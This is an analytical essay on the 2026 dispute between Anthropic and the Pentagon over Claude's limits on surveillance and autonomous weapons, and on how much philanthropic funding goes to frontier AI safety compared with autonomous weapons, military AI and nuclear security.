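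On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic forbids the use of its software for "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This claim doesn't match Lin's account, in which only the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare remained in dispute.

### Critics who thought Anthropic conceded too much

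Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, told Bloomberg on 27 February that Anthropic's standards were "a bare minimum of responsible conduct, not cause for celebration". The coalition considered the company's involvement in AI-enabled military systems alarming in itself.

She has a point, because the weapons limit doesn't restrict most military uses. Amodei listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's existing uses, and the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. The limit would also let Claude draw up target lists for officers to approve, which the coalition opposes too.

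Some effective altruists noticed that the weapons limit was conditional. An EA Forum commenter on *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* called the surveillance limit a moral one and the weapons limit "a 'not wrong but early' thing about reliability". He expected Anthropic to be happy to power such weapons once its models were good enough, and worried that some of its employees and supporters hadn't realized this. Amodei's statement supports that reading, although Amodei also requires oversight. Another commenter complained that the company's critics ignored the hard trade-offs it faced.

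Anthropic also loosened its safety policy on the day of the meeting with Hegseth. It had pledged to stop training new models unless it could guarantee safety guidelines in advance, according to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026). Nothing shows that the Pentagon's pressure caused the change. But someone who worries more about losing control of AI than about drones could fairly say that Anthropic kept the less important promise.

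### Critics who thought it overreached

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. AFPI wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that in November AFPI also used Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of frontier models against the company.

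Michael's more specific complaint was that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing a missile attack could hardly wait for a company's permission. Lin found, however, that this was an offer to relax the rules, and that nothing in the record showed Anthropic seeking any other role in operations. A limit that both sides know before they sign is also different from a veto during a battle. The Pentagon could have refused the terms and bought another model, and Amodei offered to help it switch.

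The critics' point about accountability is harder to answer, because nobody elected Amodei and his successors could drop the limit or add others. But this is a better argument for having Congress decide when the military may use autonomous weapons than for leaving the decision to the Pentagon.

### How campaigners, tech workers and funders responded

Human Rights Watch connected the dispute to the treaty most directly. On 3 March, while diplomats were meeting in Geneva, it urged governments to push back against the Pentagon's decision by strengthening the draft text. Its *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) also warned that Hegseth's January memo had apparently removed a requirement for human judgement over the use of force. Support for negotiations grew during that month's talks, but there is no sign that the dispute changed any government's position.

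Tech workers reacted faster. By 27 February, Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter asking their executives to refuse the same demands. A separate coalition representing workers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft asked those companies to reject the Pentagon's terms. On 6 March, activists with signs showing robot dogs protested on the National Mall in Washington against OpenAI's deal (Klare, 2026, *AI Goes to War*). A robotics manager at OpenAI resigned over the deal that weekend, according to AFP's *OpenAI robotics manager resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026).

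Outsiders filed 15 briefs in the Washington case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that those who filed in March included free-speech groups, trade associations, retired officers, 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians, and Google and OpenAI employees. Many of these groups normally work on civil liberties or business regulation, so they probably cared more about how the government can punish a contractor than about who chooses a drone's targets.

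On 12 March, a group that included the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Founders Pledge's fund supported in 2025, filed the brief most closely connected to the AI risk field. The grant was for other work, so it doesn't show that Founders Pledge paid for the brief. Two grant-making organizations, the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, sided with a business association in the case. Neither the Future of Life Institute nor Stop Killer Robots appears among the groups that filed in March.

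Matt Lerner of Founders Pledge cited the dispute as evidence that autonomous weapons had become part of public debate "for the first time". A 2017 film on the subject had tens of millions of views, which makes that claim doubtful. He described Anthropic's policy as a rule against AI killing without a human in the loop, but didn't mention that the company had justified it by the limits of current models. He announced no new grant or programme in response, and neither did Human Rights Watch in its statement.

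It isn't established how the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving responded to the dispute. The institute refuses Anthropic's money, so it could praise or criticize the company freely. Coefficient Giving would have found it harder to defend Anthropic without inviting suspicion, because the charity of its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had a large stake in the company.

### Whether the dispute joined the two causes

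The arguments in court connected autonomous weapons with frontier AI safety. Amodei thought Claude too unreliable to control a weapon. At the appeals hearing in May, Judge Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic and the judges drew opposite conclusions from the same weakness. Better methods for predicting how a model will behave, a central aim of frontier AI safety research, would help settle both arguments.

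OpenAI's contracts are another reason to think that control of some weapons now depends partly on control of general-purpose models. Its February agreement required "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). A commander could meet that condition by taking responsibility for a weapon that chose its own targets. In July OpenAI went further, saying its contracts did not allow its technology to be used "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

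This is close to the limit Anthropic had insisted on. Perhaps the Pentagon will accept it from a company it trusts, or perhaps "direct" has a narrow meaning in the contract. The company also says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, which would be more durable than any supplier's terms.

The weapons that campaigners fear most don't need a frontier model. A small drone that hunts people needs a camera, navigation software and a program that recognizes its targets, and many companies can supply those. Anthropic's refusal therefore doesn't prevent the mass production of such drones. Frontier models matter more for intelligence analysis, planning and perhaps the command of large swarms. These uses are closer to Christian Ruhl's worries about escalation than to the drones in *Slaughterbots*.

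The responses from AI risk organizations better fit the view that the dispute brought attention but did not move staff or money. Campaigners had statements ready within days, but these led to no known grants or new staff positions. Founders Pledge's fund spent the first half of 2026 on frontier AI, and its October grant for dialogues on AI and nuclear risk continued work it had supported for years. There is less evidence on money from larger funders, which can take months to publish their grants.

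## Counting the money for each cause

Public records show that donors spend far more on frontier AI than on autonomous weapons and military AI combined, but how much more is very uncertain. For 2025 the ratio could be anywhere from about 20 to 1 to more than 300 to 1, mainly because there are so few figures for the smaller causes. Measuring the split properly would require a list of every payment in a given year, with its final recipient and the work it paid for, and nobody keeps such a list.

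### What the public records cover

Large funders publish databases of their grants, with dates, amounts and a line or two about the purpose. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from a platform that raises money for charitable projects, takes most of its figures for Coefficient Giving from that funder's database. For 2025 it reports $324.3 million in Coefficient's main AI fund and $85.0 million in a fund for opportunities across several catastrophic risks. But totals in the database can change later, and the opportunities fund's total had recently been $97.0 million. The database also omits some of the largest grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new research organization that Coefficient announced in July 2026.

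American charities also have to file yearly tax returns, which list their income, spending and grants. The returns often appear many months late and don't sort the money by cause. For grants abroad, public charities generally report only the region, so the returns do little to show who supports a coalition based in Geneva.

Audited accounts are more reliable than annual reports, in which each organization chooses its own headings and highlights, but they often give less detail about the work. The Future of Life Institute reported $26.7 million in grants in its accounts for 2025, while Manifund found only eight grants for that year, worth $7.08 million, on the institute's website. Some of the $19.6 million difference may have gone to the institute's sister organizations, which have received large transfers before, but the accounts don't name the recipients.

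Intermediaries make the original donor even harder to identify. Most of Stop Killer Robots' money comes through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation. Small groups often receive grants through a larger charity that handles their accounts. In 2025, a $565,000 grant was recommended for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, but the official recipient was Founders Pledge's American charity. Someone who looked only at that charity's income could mistake the money for a gift to Founders Pledge.

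### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

That grant came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which since 2019 has organized giving for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. SFF is one of the easier funders to study because it publishes nearly all its recommendations with amounts.

To choose grants, SFF has outside evaluators enter a curve for each applicant, showing how much good they think each additional dollar would do. Tallinn enters similar curves for the evaluators, showing how far he wants to defer to each of them. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn can adjust the result. In 2025 twelve evaluators took part, and the round recommended $34.33 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

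However, the amounts recommended may differ from the amounts paid. About $9.7 million of the total (our calculation) was in matching pledges, which applicants receive only if they raise money elsewhere. In 2026 the main round recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants. Dustin Moskovitz, as a second funder, supplied $29.03 million of that. The $63.13 million was about $1.4 million less than the total SFF had published two weeks earlier, and in October SFF publicly withdrew one of its recommendations.

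*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the EA Forum, sorted SFF's 2025 grants by each organization's recent work. Organizations that clearly work mainly on AI received $28.2 million. Including every organization that does some AI work, the figure is $30.6 million, so AI's share works out to between 82% and 89%. Catastrophic risks other than AI and biology received at most $292,000. The author's impression is that SFF used to support a wider range of causes, including more work on nuclear war.

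No campaign against autonomous weapons appears among the 2025 grants. Perhaps none applied, since Tallinn is probably interested in the issue. He gave a keynote at the 2024 Vienna conference on these weapons. The closest recipients are RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which received $1.02 million, and the Oxford China Policy Lab, which received $719,000. Both mostly give policy advice that could belong under several headings.

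### A rule for sorting grants

Counting the money requires a rule that would lead two people to classify the same grant the same way. Most of the money in this field falls into four classes.

| Class | What belongs in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons campaigning | Work to ban or restrict weapons that select their own targets | Stop Killer Robots' small grants |
| Military AI and strategic stability | Work to make military uses of AI less dangerous, including AI in nuclear command | CNAS's 2021 working group on confidence-building measures |
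| Security policy of mixed purpose | Advice to governments on technology and security with no single subject | General support for CSET |
| Frontier AI safety and governance | Research, testing, regulation and training of people for work on the most capable models | FAR.AI's tests for manipulation by models |

A grant's stated purpose decides its class, regardless of the recipient's reputation or the funder's heading. A grant to CNAS for a dialogue about frontier AI therefore counts as frontier AI, even though CNAS is a security think tank. Funders' headings can be misleading. For example, the Packard Foundation gave $450,000 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from different countries discuss the risks of advanced AI. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists part of the money under "Special Initiatives" and the rest under a heading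 about democracy and rights. Someone who searched the foundation's grants for an AI heading would miss both parts.

A grant given only for general support is classified by the recipient's work over the previous two years. If at least three-quarters of that work falls in one class, the whole grant goes there. Otherwise it goes in the mixed class, and the totals for the other classes are reported as a minimum and a maximum. The threshold is arbitrary, but a fixed one is better than deciding each case by intuition.

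The four classes exclude nuclear work unrelated to AI, so that a dialogue on Russian missiles, for example, doesn't inflate the total for military AI. Some cases are hard to classify. In 2025 Founders Pledge funded research on how to end a nuclear war once it has begun, including the possible effects of AI. This count excludes the grant because its main subject is nuclear war.

### How totals go wrong

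Even when every grant is classified correctly, the total can be badly wrong, most often because some grants cover several years. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field. Counting both grants in the year they were approved adds more than $138 million to that year's total, but the funding works out to only about $58 million a year. Counting commitments this way exaggerates current spending when a field is growing quickly. It can also make an organization seem to have no income. CSET received no new general grant from Open Philanthropy after 2021, but it expected to keep spending earlier ones until 2025.

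A better method is to spread each grant evenly over its term. That works for a few large grants, but for Coefficient's 2025 total it would mean looking up the terms of 232 grants, plus any from earlier years that were still running.

Double counting is nearly as common, because donors give to organizations that make grants themselves. FAR.AI raised more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, and its main supporters included Coefficient Giving and CSET. Since Coefficient had long been CSET's largest donor, the same dollar could be counted in Coefficient's grants, CSET's grants, and FAR.AI's income. Money can also be counted twice when donors work together. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* counts over $200 million that the organization directed, across all its causes, for donors other than Good Ventures, and those donors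 may well count the same gifts as their own.

The solution is to count the money at only one point, either when it leaves the original donor or when someone spends it on work. The second is more accurate, but it requires accounts from hundreds of small organizations.

Money moved into an endowment, like much of the Future of Life Institute's $372.7 million in grants for 2022, shouldn't count as spending. Neither should money a fund has received but not yet granted. Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund granted only about a fifth of what it took in during 2025 (calculated). The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced commitments of $815 million by late September 2026 but had paid out only about $200 million. Both figures cover everything it funds, including medical research.

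Similar names can also cause counting errors. The Lightcone Foundation holds the Future of Life Institute's endowment, while Lightcone Commons is a separate grant-making project that started in 2026. A spreadsheet that matched recipients by the first word of their names would count them as one recipient.

Currency conversion matters less but still needs a rule, such as converting each payment at the average exchange rate for its year. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to AI safety over three to seven years. That is between €7.1 million and €16.7 million a year, so the uncertain schedule affects the annual figure much more than the exchange rate does. Gifts of cryptocurrency are best valued at the price the charity got when it sold the coins.

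### Company and government budgets

It is harder to decide whether company and government budgets belong in the count. Nvidia has promised computing worth $250 million over five years for safety and security research in Britain. That is more than any philanthropist in Manifund's table gave in 2025 except Coefficient, but Nvidia set the value of its own product. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a research fund of more than £27 million whose backers include foundations, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Nobody has published how much each backer contributed, so the philanthropic share cannot be worked out.

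Leaving these budgets out makes sense for measuring how charities and donors divide their effort, but less so for judging whether a problem is neglected, because a safety researcher on a company's payroll may do the same work as one on a grant. A count that includes these budgets should include them for every cause. AI companies' safety teams would then count towards frontier AI, and the diplomats who negotiate in Geneva and the military engineers who test weapons for reliability would count towards autonomous weapons. The engineers alone might cost more than all the charities that work on these weapons.

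### Estimates for AI safety in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 figures in Manifund's table add up to $566 million. Coefficient Giving supplied $409 million of this. Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors, directed $60 million, and no other funder gave more than $35 million.

A cautious total is about $470 million. It leaves out Coefficient's opportunities fund, which isn't only for AI, counts only the SFF grants that clearly went to AI, and subtracts $1.75 million that one fund gave through Manifund's own platform. A generous total is about $640 million. It keeps the opportunities fund, replaces the $324.3 million in Coefficient's database with the $351 million that Coefficient Giving says it committed, and adds everything the Future of Life Institute spent.

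Spending in 2026 will be much higher, but the estimates are weaker because they rely on plans. The expected amounts in Manifund's table add up to $1.85 billion, and two of the largest are partly guesses. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is based on a June statement that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. It had not published a list of them by November. The $200 million for Longview comes from a hiring page that the organization later removed. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) based its estimate on Longview's published running total, which had risen from $89 million to $266 million in half a year. Doubling that increase for a full year gives about $350 million.

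With that higher figure for Longview, the 2026 total rises to $2.0 billion. The total falls to about $1.5 billion if Longview directs no more than it did in 2025, the OpenAI Foundation makes only the grants it described in June, the Astralis Foundation gives only the $60 million it had raised by August, and the donors to Lightcone Commons are already counted elsewhere in the table (our calculation).

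Coefficient accounts for about half to two-thirds of these totals (arithmetic), and its figures are hard to reconcile. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it said in September 2026 that it was on track for over $1 billion that year. The same month, TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reported that Coefficient expected to give away $2 billion in 2026 for all causes, about half of it to global health charities. The remaining $1 billion can't cover more than $1 billion for AI as well as over $150 million for biosecurity and Coefficient's work on farm animals. Most likely, the commitments include money Coefficient will pay in later years. If so, its payments for AI safety in 2026 are well below $1.5 billion.

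Much of the money that donors expect after 2026 depends on the share prices of AI companies. TNW pointed out that a fall in those prices would shrink the budget for outside scrutiny of the companies.

### The main organizations side by side

The table below applies the four classes to the most recent figures. The estimate for the Future of Life Institute's work on weapons and military AI assumes, as in 2024, that one or two of every 22 employees worked on these subjects and that every employee accounted for an equal share of the $19.5 million the institute spent on its own work in 2025. The upper figure may be too high, because $5.8 million of that went to marketing, and probably little of the marketing was about weapons.

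| Organization | Period | Amount | Class | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots, small grants only | April 2024 to March 2025 | $0.23 million | Weapons campaigning | Stop Killer Robots |
| Future of Life Institute, weapons and military AI | 2025 | $0.9–1.8 million (arithmetic) | Weapons campaigning and military AI | Future of Life Institute |
| Future of Life Institute, other spending | 2025 | $44–45 million (arithmetic) | Mostly frontier AI | Future of Life Institute |
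| Founders Pledge's fund, AI grants | 2025 | $0.99 million (arithmetic) | Frontier AI | Founders Pledge |
| Founders Pledge's fund, nuclear grants | 2025 | $0.69 million (arithmetic) | Outside the four classes | Founders Pledge |
| CSET, from Open Philanthropy | Yearly average, 2019–2025 | $14.6 million (arithmetic) | Mixed security policy | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures |
| RAND's technology center, from SFF | 2025 | $1.0 million | Mixed security policy | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
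| SFF, AI grants | 2025 | $28–31 million | Mostly frontier AI | *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* |
| Longview Philanthropy | 2025 | $60 million | Frontier AI | Manifund |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $324–409 million | Mostly frontier AI | Manifund |
| Five smaller funders in Manifund's table | 2025 | $62 million (arithmetic) | Frontier AI | Manifund |

Adding the rows doesn't give a total for the field, because some overlap. SFF's grant to RAND, for example, is probably also counted among SFF's AI grants.

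The table has no separate row for military AI and strategic stability because none of the grants Founders Pledge's fund made in 2025 was mainly about this topic. However, Founders Pledge's estimate of donor spending on unofficial diplomacy, $1 million to $4 million a year, includes some talks on military AI.

Judging by its eight staff, its small grants and the delegations it sends to Geneva, Stop Killer Robots might spend $1 million to $2 million a year. Adding the institute's work and the money for unofficial diplomacy gives a range of about $2 million to $8 million for autonomous weapons and military AI together. The low end includes none of the diplomacy money and the high end includes all of it. The true figure could be higher, because Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch pay their own staff to work on these weapons and think tanks use other grants for research on military AI.

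### Classifying CSET's grants in different ways

The choice of which cause to count CSET's funding under can make a large difference. Its three AI grants from Open Philanthropy ($55 million, $8 million and $38.92 million) total $101.92 million, or about $14.6 million a year over the seven years that CSET expected its funding to cover. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures list the grants under risks from advanced AI, though the reasons for the $55 million grant included arms races and first strikes.

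To show the effect, this example uses $550 million for frontier AI and $5 million for autonomous weapons and military AI, both near the middle of the ranges for 2025. Neither figure includes CSET's money because its grants date from earlier years.

It would be more accurate to divide CSET's $14.6 million by the subjects of its publications than to count it all as frontier AI, following the funder's heading, or all as military AI, on the view that CSET is a defence think tank. But nobody seems to have counted the publications by subject. As an illustration, suppose that 25% of CSET's work concerns military AI, 15% frontier AI, and 60% neither, because it is about the chip industry, China's economy or the American workforce.

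| Treatment of CSET's $14.6 million | Frontier AI | Weapons and military AI | Ratio (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frontier AI | $564.6 million | $5.0 million | 113 to 1 |
| All military AI | $550.0 million | $19.6 million | 28 to 1 |
| Divided by subject (assumed shares) | $552.2 million | $8.6 million | 64 to 1 |

Moving a single think tank, CSET, from one class to the other changes the ratio by a factor of four. Nearly all of the change comes from the smaller side, because $14.6 million is less than 3% of $550 million but about three times $5 million. The ratio also depends on how much of CSET's work is assumed to be on military AI. It would be about 85 to 1 at 10% and about 51 to 1 at 40%.

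The funder's heading is a reasonable guide to what Open Philanthropy hoped to achieve, but dividing the money by subject better shows what it paid for. Treating it all as military AI is the least accurate choice because so much of CSET's work is about industry and workers. Under the coding rule, the money goes in the mixed class, which leaves a ratio of 110 to 1 and a separate line of $14.6 million that readers can assign as they like.

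If we use the full ranges instead of the middle figures, frontier AI gets between about 20 and 330 times as much money as weapons and military AI. The low end combines the cautious total for frontier AI with the highest estimate for weapons and military AI, and counts all of CSET as military. The records don't support a more precise figure, such as exactly 1% of the money going to weapons work.

Whether the ratio is 28 or 113 still matters to a donor who takes neglectedness into account. Suppose that a 1% increase in funding solves the same share of either problem, and that the donor thinks solving the frontier problem is worth 50 times as much as solving the autonomous weapons problem. The donor would fund work on autonomous weapons if CSET is counted under the funder's heading (a ratio of 113), but work on frontier AI if CSET counts as military (a ratio of 28). However, the military total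 that includes CSET covers a wider problem, so the donor would also have to revise the figure of 50 when using that total.

### Nuclear-security philanthropy

Many people who study military AI think its worst effect would be to make nuclear war more likely, so the money for preventing nuclear war is a useful comparison. The available figures come from the Peace and Security Funding Map, a database of foundations' grants, as reported in the forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*. Recorded grants totaled $45.9 million in 2016 and peaked at $83.7 million in 2018, then fell to $49.8 million in 2019, $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. Large multi-year grants may explain some of the peak, if the database counts them in the year they were awarded.

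Nuclear security also lost one of its largest donors. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supported the field since the 1980s, announced in 2021 that it was leaving. In Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, grantees said that nuclear security was having more trouble than the other fields the foundation had left, partly because it has so few funders.

Some money came back in 2025, when four funders, including Founders Pledge and Longview, launched a consortium with $10.2 million to give away over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). Carnegie Corporation's *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants* (2026) reported that the consortium's first open call drew nearly 500 applications and that it chose 12 projects to receive a total of $5.44 million.

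The nuclear data end in 2021, so they allow only a rough comparison with AI safety funding in 2025. If nuclear philanthropy in 2025 was between its 2019 and 2021 levels, AI safety received roughly 9 to 24 times as much (arithmetic). The gap is clearly large, since Coefficient's one grant to Resolution is bigger than all the nuclear grants in the database for 2019, 2020 and 2021 combined, which total $110.5 million (arithmetic).

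### Why a small budget doesn't prove neglect

It is tempting to conclude from these ratios that donors neglect autonomous weapons and nuclear war. They might, but budgets alone can't show it.

The two causes have very different costs. Coefficient encourages its AI grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and salaries high enough to compete for the best researchers. A treaty campaign mostly needs organizers, flights and meeting rooms. It could be fully funded at $3 million a year, while a research group that trains models might be short of money at $30 million.

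Extra money also helps only if there is something useful to spend it on. Another ten campaigners in Geneva wouldn't stop Russia and the United States from blocking a treaty. The evidence on whether good projects lack money is mixed. Founders Pledge's fund had far more money left in late 2025 than it had granted that year, which suggests that it was short of projects or of staff to assess them. The nuclear consortium, by contrast, could fund only 12 of nearly 500 applications. Many of the others may have been weak, but probably more than 12 were worth funding.

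After MacArthur left, Founders Pledge estimated that the nuclear field would be more than $7 million short. It paid for a study of what the field was losing rather than simply filling the gap. In *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security*, it reasoned that if the withdrawal endangered no important projects, other donors could do more good by spending the $7 million elsewhere. The same test would suit autonomous weapons. A donor could ask Stop Killer Robots and its members which projects they turned down last year for lack of money, and what those projects would have achieved.

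A large budget doesn't prove that a cause has enough, either. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that it expects to keep turning down even good proposals so it can concentrate on its most important ones. People who agree on every figure in the table could still disagree about where the next million dollars should go. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone within a few years could reasonably consider $2 billion a year far too little, while someone who thinks that very unlikely could consider even the $470 million of 2025 too much.
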